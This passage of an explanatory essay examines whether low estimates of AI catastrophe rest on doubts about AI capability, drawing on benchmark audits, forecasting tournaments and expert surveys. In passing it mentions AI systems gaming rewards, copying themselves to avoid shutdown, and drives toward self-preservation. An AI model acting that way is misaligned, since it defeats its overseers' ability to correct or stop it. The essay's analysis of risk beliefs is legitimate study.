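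A machine that converses well could still be relying on tricks. Block suggested that one with fewer stored conversations and some clever shortcuts might do as well as most people, since people misread questions and get bored. Experiments can test how far the shortcuts reach. Block's example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other shows how. Anyone who knows his method can predict that he will play terribly if one of the grandmasters leaves.

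### Stochastic parrots

The current form of the objection comes from the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A language model learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described such a model as stitching words together according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning", and called it a stochastic parrot (stochastic means random).

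One theoretical argument starts from the premise that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A model learns from text that contains only the forms, so it has no access to the meanings. Like Searle's argument, this supports the claim that machines don't understand.

Bender and colleagues also had evidence that the models' performance wouldn't carry over. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, had achieved very high scores on tests of language understanding. Researchers then found that the models were using accidental cues in the tests, and that their scores fell when the cues were removed. For instance, if the right answers in a test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well by preferring answers with "not".

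The argument from meaning is less useful for predicting what a model will fail at. A program trained only on written sums has no access to apples or coins, but it might still learn to add, and then it would get new sums right. We would have to test it to find out whether it had learned to add or had only memorised the examples. The premise about text also describes current systems less well, because developers now train many models on pictures too, and reward them for writing code that works. The evidence about accidental cues is more relevant to ability, but it concerned earlier models, and researchers have to collect it again for new ones.

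Bender and colleagues thought language models could do harm. They worried, for example, that extremists would use the models to fill recruitment forums with convincing messages. They also described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The program was dangerous partly because it did not understand what it was translating.

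### What a system knows and what it does

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction because people who know a language still misspeak and get lost in long sentences. Someone who says a machine only imitates usually means it has the performance without the competence.

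Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, was more concerned with the opposite mistake of inferring a lack of competence from bad performance. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. But they have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested their knowledge with puppet shows. Babies looked longer at objects that floated in the air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating ones surprised them.

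Sometimes a fairer test confirms the difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

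Machines make mistakes that look as strange as a baby's. Firestone described image programs that labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow, and a very slightly altered picture of an orange a power drill. The programs often had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which people don't, and they receive images in a different form than the human eye does. He recommended giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, and adapting the task to each. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models, to compare them fairly with people.

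A machine's success can also mislead. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that people wrongly judge machines as they would judge a person. Someone who can explain a contract in French can almost certainly order lunch in French, but a machine that can do the first may fail at the second. Firestone mentioned systems that solved college-level mathematics problems but couldn't add up seven ones. A single result, good or bad, is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's abilities than of a person's.

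### Comparing machines with imaginary humans

Some critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a standard that people don't meet either. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) called this mistake anthropofabulation and applied the term to judgments of animals as well. One of his examples is the complaint that neural networks need far too much data. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 recorded human games and then played more than 100 million against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replied that human learning involves many more examples than people usually assume. He also argued that people make decisions that nobody can fully explain, and find ways to collect a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, just as machines do.

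Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, made a similar charge against people who call language models stochastic parrots. They argued that such critics often imagine humans reasoning through deep understanding, when people mostly rely on probabilities and rules of thumb. Their review covers 363 articles, but it is a narrative review, written to support the case that human and artificial cognition are very similar. This format gave them considerable freedom to choose what to emphasise, so the review is weaker support than the number of articles suggests.

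We would expect an inflated view of the human mind both from someone protecting human distinctiveness and from someone who has simply never counted their own mistakes.

A more accurate view of humans doesn't show what machines can do. If people are also pattern matchers, then pattern matching can produce impressive results, but a particular machine may still match the wrong patterns. Buckner set aside the question of whether neural networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, and said it was still open. His defence of neural networks therefore doesn't answer the objection that what they learn may not carry over to such tasks.

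### Reading a mind into fluent text

People can also make the opposite error and credit a machine with far more than it has. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. The "ELIZA effect", named after it, is the tendency to read a mind into a program's fluent text.

Block explained how the program worked. It looked for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It swapped "you" and "I" to turn statements into questions. It also stored sentences containing "my" and asked about one of them when it found no keyword in a new remark. A version of the program took only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk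 to it in private.

Bender and colleagues explained this by how people understand each other. People work out what a speaker means by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same when they read a text by someone they have never met. The habit is so automatic that it persists even when the text comes from a program that has no beliefs or intentions. Readers then supply much of the meaning themselves and attribute it to the program.

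The ELIZA effect is a real bias that doubters are right to correct for. A reader who marks down a poem because it is labeled as AI-written may still be far too impressed by a chatbot that asks about her father. But Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to find out what it could do. Anyone who suspects that the ELIZA effect is making people overrate a current system can test the system the same way, by trying to make it fail.

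### Tests that leaked

Doubters have good reason to distrust some of the scores that AI companies report. Developers train language models on much of the internet, and if a test is on the internet, a model may have learned the answers. One way to estimate how much this matters is to compare its score on published problems with its score on new ones of the same difficulty. If it has memorised a share *m* of the published problems, and solves the rest as often as it solves new ones, then

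published score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × new score

If a model scores 70% on published problems and 40% on new ones, it would have memorised half of the published ones, since getting all of those right and 40% of the rest gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If it scored 70% on both, it would have memorised none of them, or at least gained nothing from doing so.

This has been a problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects that companies long used to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit saying the test no longer measured coding ability. The leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) describes the test's flaws in *SWE-bench Verified*, as does The Decoder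 in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. Memorised answers raise a model's score, while faulty checks lower it. When a problem has both flaws, a model that works out a correct solution may fail the check, while one that remembers the official solution passes. People who said that high scores on this test partly reflected memory were right. But the audit doesn't show that the models can't program, and some of the solutions marked as failures were correct.

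### Tests with new problems

If models only repeat what they have seen, they should do badly on problems they can't have seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, doesn't publish the games it uses for its official scores. People can solve all of these games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, which is about what one would expect if the objection were right.

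The scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can see and remember. The foundation obtained the lower score with its standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. For the higher score, it used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. OpenAI said that its model had saturated the test, meaning that there was almost nothing left to gain. The Next Web (2026) objected in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,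 roughly means AI that can do everything people can.)

The right score depends on the question. The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with its competitors. But the higher score also matters for judging what people could do with Astra, because people will use the best harness they can get. Like the puppet shows for babies, a harness that helps a model keep track of a long game removes an obstacle that may have hidden an ability. If a harness contained hints about how to solve the games, we would learn much less from the score.

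A model that could only repeat stored answers shouldn't have reached even 62.7%. Astra may have practised on similar games, so the result shows only that its skill carries over to new games of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

Results in mathematics are similar. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems, most of which Epoch keeps private. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved.

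Those two percentages aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has had access to many of its problems, so a high score by an OpenAI model is weaker evidence than it would be on problems the company had never seen. Still, the corrections and OpenAI's access would have to explain an enormous difference between the scores.

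These results make it hard to argue that the best models merely repeat their training data. They leave more room for doubt about work that is unlike a test. Games and mathematics problems have definite solutions, and a model can get feedback fairly soon. Running a company for a year has no definite solution and gives slower feedback, so a doubter may reasonably want to see a machine do it before believing that it can.

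### What would count against it?

The objection is sound when it predicts a failure that somebody can check. "It only imitates, so it will get this problem wrong if you change the numbers and add an irrelevant detail" is a good objection, even if it turns out to be mistaken, because either result is evidence about the machine. Suppose a doubter gives a model a 10% chance of solving a set of new problems and an enthusiast gives it 60%. Success would favour the enthusiast's view by 6 to 1, and failure would favour the doubter's by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1.

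The objection is suspect when no result would count against it. Someone might call a model's failure on a new problem mere imitation, and its success very good imitation. That person might be right that the model doesn't understand anything. Searle openly held that no performance could prove that a program understands, which is a respectable position about understanding. But that position gives no reason to expect the model to fail at the next problem, so it can't support a low estimate of what machines will be able to do.

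Enthusiasts can make the same mistake with the distinction between performance and competence. If a model fails a test, they may say it had the ability all along and blame a badly worded question or a poor harness. Firestone's examples show that this is sometimes true. Psychologists found it was true of babies by building a better test, but the same approach with Nim Chimpsky gave the opposite answer. An enthusiast who blames the harness should therefore be willing to name a better one and predict the model's score with it.

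## Do low catastrophe estimates rest on doubts about what AI can do?

The earlier formula for a catastrophe estimate had a single number for the chance of disaster once machines are dangerously capable. Splitting that number in two shows more clearly where people disagree:

catastrophe estimate = P(capable) × P(harmful | capable) × P(catastrophe | harmful)

P(capable) is the chance that somebody builds highly capable AI. P(harmful | capable) is the chance that people then misuse it or that it acts against people. P(catastrophe | harmful) is the chance that this ends in extinction or a comparable disaster that people don't recover from. The formula leaves out disasters from less capable AI, which would add something to each estimate.

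Suppose a chemist thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build highly capable AI. If someone does, she gives a 20% chance that it turns harmful, and then a 50% chance of catastrophe. Her estimate is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%

The man in the earlier example, who expected very able machines but trusted people to keep control of them, reaches nearly the same total. Suppose he is a programmer who gives a 2% chance that such AI turns harmful and agrees with the chemist about the rest. His estimate is

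0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.9%

Capability discounting could therefore explain only the chemist's low estimate. The difference isn't visible in their totals, but if news about AI made both certain that highly capable AI was coming, her estimate would rise to 10% and his to only 1%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), into components, four in this case. It lists published totals that range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, to almost 100% for the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Its component values are admittedly rough guesses that fit those totals, and many other combinations would fit them too. To find out why a person's estimate is low, someone has to ask them separately about what AI can do.

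### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 people for a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting many kinds of events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

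The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3% (discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 2024). For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%, respectively.

The superforecasters also expected less from AI in the near future. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the experts gave 9%. This ninefold difference is close to the eightfold difference in their extinction estimates, which appears to support the claim but doesn't settle it.

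But one question was about 2030 and the other about 2100, and someone can doubt that AGI will arrive within eight years and still be nearly sure that it will arrive within eighty. The tournament also asked about extinction by 2030, and the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a 200-fold difference. Even if AI couldn't cause extinction by then without AGI, the disagreement about AGI would explain only a factor of nine, leaving a factor of about 22 unexplained. This calculation is very rough, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a million and one in five thousand. Still, doubts about what AI can do don't seem to be the main reason for the gap.

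### How the AI forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
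| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters underestimated it more, and they also gave the lower catastrophe estimates.

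This is evidence that they were wrong, but it doesn't explain why. The climate questions are a useful comparison because nobody regards the technology involved as a rival. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

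The superforecasters expected less technical change than the experts in both subjects, which made their forecasts worse for AI and better for climate technology. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain both results, while a threat to human uniqueness would not explain forecasts about things like the price of hydrogen. Such a threat could still have lowered the AI forecasts further, but showing this would require evidence that superforecasters expected less progress in AI than their usual caution would explain.

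The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A superforecaster's poor forecast of a mathematics score is therefore a weak reason to dismiss their catastrophe estimate, at least until more questions have been resolved.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly about AI and examined their reasons closely. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were experts the researchers found through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, where many people worry about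 AI.

The skeptics and the concerned participants read, argued online and spoke on video calls over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of one from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

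The two sides hardly differed on whether anyone would develop powerful AI, which the researchers defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that this would happen by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

If every existential catastrophe from AI requires such a system, dividing each group's catastrophe estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists:

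0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13% for the skeptics

20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23% for the concerned group

Dividing medians like this is only approximate, because the median answers may come from different people. But becoming certain of powerful AI would raise these skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%, so they clearly resemble the programmer rather than the chemist.

They also don't seem to be protecting human uniqueness by discounting what machines can do, since they thought machines would very probably surpass people at nearly all paid mental work within the century.

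Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' minds. Progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to either side, though it should have mattered to the skeptics if doubts about ability were keeping their estimates low. The skeptics cared more about demonstrations of danger, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to a real case. Even the best question would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

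### A higher bar for ability

Doubts about what AI can do were part of the skeptics' reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement, and one is how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains, not just overtake them in most. Some skeptics said that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Another source of disagreement was whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every human, which depends partly on the AI and partly on how hard it is to kill people who live on remote islands and in submarines.

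The other two were how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society will respond to the danger. A skeptic can be optimistic about either without doubting what AI can do. For example, a skeptic who trusts governments to act in time may be too trusting, but he isn't discounting the AI's abilities.

Whether low catastrophe estimates rest on doubts about what AI can do therefore depends partly on how capable an AI must be to count as "highly capable." If only AI far beyond humans could cause an existential catastrophe, the formula should use the skeptics' probability of such AI by 2100 instead of their 90%. The researchers named that probability as a subject for further work.

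A calculation shows how low that number would have to be. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe overall, so on the same assumption, their chance of catastrophe given far-superhuman AI must be at least 20%. If the skeptics agreed with them about that and differed only about ability, their probability of far-superhuman AI by 2100 could be no more than

0.12% ÷ 20% = 0.6%

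Doubts about whether AI will reach the highest levels of ability may well lower the skeptics' estimates, but they would have to combine with doubts about AI's goals or opportunities to explain such low estimates. It would be strange to give a 90% chance to AI that surpasses humans in 95% of economic domains and only 0.6% to AI that goes far beyond humans.

The two groups also disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. This gap may reflect more than a disagreement about AI's abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the summary that the answer depends on much besides how powerful AI is. For instance, people might hand decisions to AI advisers that faithfully serve them, or slowly merge with machines.

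The skeptics were not very comfortable about the long run, although someone looking for a motive could call 2450 a comfortable date because nobody now alive expects to live to see humans humiliated. Their median probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. Some skeptics called even a 1% risk high. The two groups mostly disagreed about how fast the world changes, as they had in the tournament.

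The collaboration involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how typical these skeptics are. They may have been unusually thoughtful, and someone who has thought about the question only briefly might reason quite differently. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), an account of the project, later appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*.

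### What changes if AI advances quickly

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public for its *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for two futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

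| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This is good evidence for the last step of the claim, which links AI's ability to catastrophe. Experts think more capable AI would be more dangerous, so if they expected AI to be less capable, their estimates of catastrophe should be lower. Even forecasters who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

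The medians also indicate roughly how much discounting could matter. Suppose someone accepts them and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, with nothing in between. Her catastrophe estimate for 2100 is 6% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%). If a threat to human uniqueness led her to lower her probability of rapid progress to 25%, her estimate would fall to 4%. That's a considerable change, but even if she ruled out rapid progress entirely, her estimate would be 2%, far above those of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration.

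The estimate doesn't fall further partly because slow progress until 2030 leaves seventy years for AI to improve. Someone who thought AI would never match humans might give a much lower number, but few of the panel's forecasters seem to think that. In spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here meant AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

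In 2022, superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than experts were, but their doubts evidently weren't fixed. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8, superforecasters raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. If superforecasters had been protecting a belief in human distinctiveness, one might expect them to have held on to their doubts.

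The forecasts may still be too cautious. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they would take a skilled person. The median expert predicted that the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that could manage 3.1-hour tasks.

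### What the public expects

The general public fits the claim better than the forecasters do. The median member of the public expected a model to handle eight-hour software tasks at that level of reliability in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public viewed AI less favorably too, with 42.0% expecting it to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, against 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

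So the public on average expects AI to be less capable, less likely to cause a major accident or attack, and less beneficial. We would expect roughly this pattern if people who feel threatened by machines console themselves by doubting them. But it may instead reflect how little most people know about software tests. The averages also don't establish that the same people hold all three views, and an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction.

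*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports another survey, conducted in May 2024, of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. It asked whether AI would need subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive, to do various human tasks. Most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books. There was no task in the survey that a majority of researchers thought required it.

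This resembles inferring "it can't do the job" from "it doesn't feel anything". Someone who thinks that a judge must be able to feel, and that no machine ever will, would conclude that no machine can be a judge. But most people weren't at all confident that machines will never feel. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public's median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%, against 10% among researchers. The public's median probability that it would do so by 2100 was 60%. They also found that 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. People who hold that view and also deny that machines can feel would have a reason to worry less besides doubts about what machines can do.

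Some people who campaign to pause AI development report that the objection they hear most often, from students and strangers on the street, is that AI won't be very powerful. This may be true of the people they meet, but it is an anecdote, and people who stop to argue with a campaigner aren't a random sample. Some may say AI can't do much because they want to end the conversation, while others may sincerely believe it because their only experience of AI is a bad customer-service bot.

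### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

AI experts who haven't volunteered for months of forecasting express more doubt about what AI can do. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce it. This skepticism was stronger among academics, whose average agreement that AGI is too far away was 3.18 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.86 among AI safety researchers.

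Field found two clusters of beliefs. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (43% of the whole sample did), that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own (37%), and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly (35%). In the other, people saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation. Field described the belief that AGI is too far away as highly correlated with other beliefs, but it wasn't among the statements with the strongest correlations, which were mainly about control.

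People in the "tool" cluster also tended to want AGI sooner. This doesn't fit well with an explanation based on threat, because people who feared losing their special status to a machine would presumably be less eager to build one soon.

They might protect human uniqueness in a different way. Someone can accept that machines will be brilliant and still insist that only living things have goals of their own. This belief keeps humans distinct from machines, and it lowers the catastrophe estimate by reducing P(harmful | capable) without changing P(capable). It isn't a form of capability discounting, but it would be a more plausible version of the claim for people like the programmer. It would also be a less complete defence against worry, since people can misuse a machine that has no goals.

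Field offers a less psychological explanation for the low estimates, which is unfamiliarity with the arguments for worrying. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas like this. They may never have met these arguments, or they may have seen no point in reading about a danger they already thought was imaginary.

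Agreement with a short statement is also a poor substitute for a catastrophe estimate. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They might have been thinking of catastrophes from AI well short of AGI, or they might have answered without much thought. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

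### How optimists argue

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, and to break them into their premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

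The optimists used both kinds of reason. Ten speakers gave the chemist's reason, arguing that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six arguments used the programmer's reason, that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm us because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Others relied on gradual progress and good engineering. Doubt about a near-term path to superintelligence was common, but optimism didn't depend on it. Since most conclusions rested on a single argument, this doubt supported about one in nine of the optimistic conclusions.

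Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement. Of these roots, 40.1% were about cause and effect, 25.7% were about forecasts, and only 19.0% were about present facts, which presumably include what current systems can do. The researchers made no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and speakers' private reasons may differ from the ones they give on a podcast.

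LeCun gives a very low estimate without relying mainly on weak machines. A product of probabilities is zero only if one of them is zero, and in his published reasoning that one isn't obviously P(capable). His arguments in a 2024 interview with Fridman assume that AI will become quite capable. He argued that when AI systems try to manipulate people, they will have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart as the attacker and will work like a spam filter. He also argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

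He did expect superintelligence to emerge gradually, which is a form of skepticism about how fast AI's capabilities will grow. Yampolskiy, whose estimate Field gives as 99%, rejects this view. He expects AI to keep improving and modifying itself, and he compares controlling it forever to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug. He also thinks people would get no second chance. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable. They disagree about whether safety measures can keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

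Some people doubt AI's abilities and still worry about its risks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent years criticizing language models as unreliable, yet in 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems. His low opinion of current systems evidently hasn't made him relaxed about AI, though signing the letter isn't the same as giving a high catastrophe estimate.

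### The missing measurement

These surveys connect estimates of AI's ability to estimates of catastrophe, but the reports include nothing on whether a threat to human uniqueness influenced either one. The android experiments measured threat and perceived harm but did not collect estimates of the probability of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that motives might help explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little, and suggested studying the personalities of the two sides. They noticed, for example, that the skeptics met deadlines more reliably.

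The researchers also found that participants on both sides would change their own estimates considerably if their peers did. This could be because participants want to agree with their own side, which would be closer to Kahan's identity-protective cognition than to defending a whole species. The researchers thought it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence.

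The institute's panel already asks the same people about AI's abilities and about catastrophe. Adding a few statements from the Belief in Human Nature and Uniqueness Scale would show whether the people who care most about human uniqueness give lower estimates of both. A correlation wouldn't prove that they gave lower estimates to protect human uniqueness, but finding none among several hundred people would be substantial evidence against that claim.

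## Can identity protection be told apart from doubt based on evidence?

Commentators have accused each other of wishful thinking about AI without survey evidence of that kind. In late 2025 Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist (not the Rosenberg who studied forecasters), published an essay called "The rise of AI denialism" on Big Think. He made the same case in a guest essay for VentureBeat. After OpenAI released GPT-5 to mixed reviews that summer, he wrote, pundits began to claim that progress was slowing, that the industry was a financial bubble, and that AI produced "slop". Rosenberg believes the public accepts these claims because people are in denial, the first stage of grief, over the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy". He calls the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

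His evidence is mostly about AI, not about the people who doubt it. For example, he cites a survey in which 85% of organizations had increased their AI investment in 2025. This may suggest that the doubters are wrong, but it doesn't explain why they doubt. He presents the grief explanation as a personal belief. Talk of a bubble is also a poor sign of capability discounting, because people can think both that AI companies are overvalued and that AI is very capable. Many investors lost money on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still transformed the economy.

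The political scientist Mounk had used the word a few months earlier, in July 2025, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He applied it to articles that dismiss AI as incompetent, call it a stochastic parrot, or predict that it won't change the economy much. He mostly argues that these articles are mistaken. If chatbots finish in moments what took skilled people weeks, he says, the world will change regardless of how the chatbots do it. But he concedes that the promised productivity gains had not yet appeared. A person who doubts that they will appear soon disagrees with his forecast but isn't denying anything that has happened.

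Others have applied the accusation to danger as well as ability. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, directed it at people who play down AI's destructive power. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected, six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on AI safety, partly arguing that researchers find the risks too unsettling to face. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* uses all five stages and describes AI as a "Copernican Trauma" that reveals intelligence isn't unique to humans. When used to diagnose individuals, the five stages fit almost any reaction. A doubter can be labelled as in denial, a furious illustrator as angry, a regulator as bargaining, and someone who expects extinction as depressed.

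Emily Bender, the linguist who cowrote the paper on stochastic parrots, replied to Rosenberg in January in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She described him as the CEO of an AI company and complained that he argued with pundits he didn't name. She thinks the word "denialism" lets people dismiss critics without hearing them out, by portraying them as frightened, badly informed or wishful. She says they are none of these things and are actively fighting a project they reject.

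Neither Bender's account of her own side nor Rosenberg's business interest is enough to establish whether doubt about AI comes from identity protection or evidence. People who build a biased case usually don't notice the bias, as Kunda described, so Bender's account can't rule it out. Rosenberg probably gains if people think AI is powerful, but he also warns that AI systems could learn to manipulate people by reading their emotions. He argued the side against AI in a 2026 debate, according to Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026).

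Bender also criticized Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had urged critics to try the hardest possible tests of what AI can do. She answered that it isn't her job to set up test cases for technology companies. This is reasonable for someone who mainly objects to how companies make and sell these systems, but it means nobody can check how test results would affect her opinion of what the systems can do. She might add that "AI's abilities" is a confused phrase. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" covers unrelated technologies, such as programs that predict protein shapes, recommend films or play chess. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking about a named system and a particular task.

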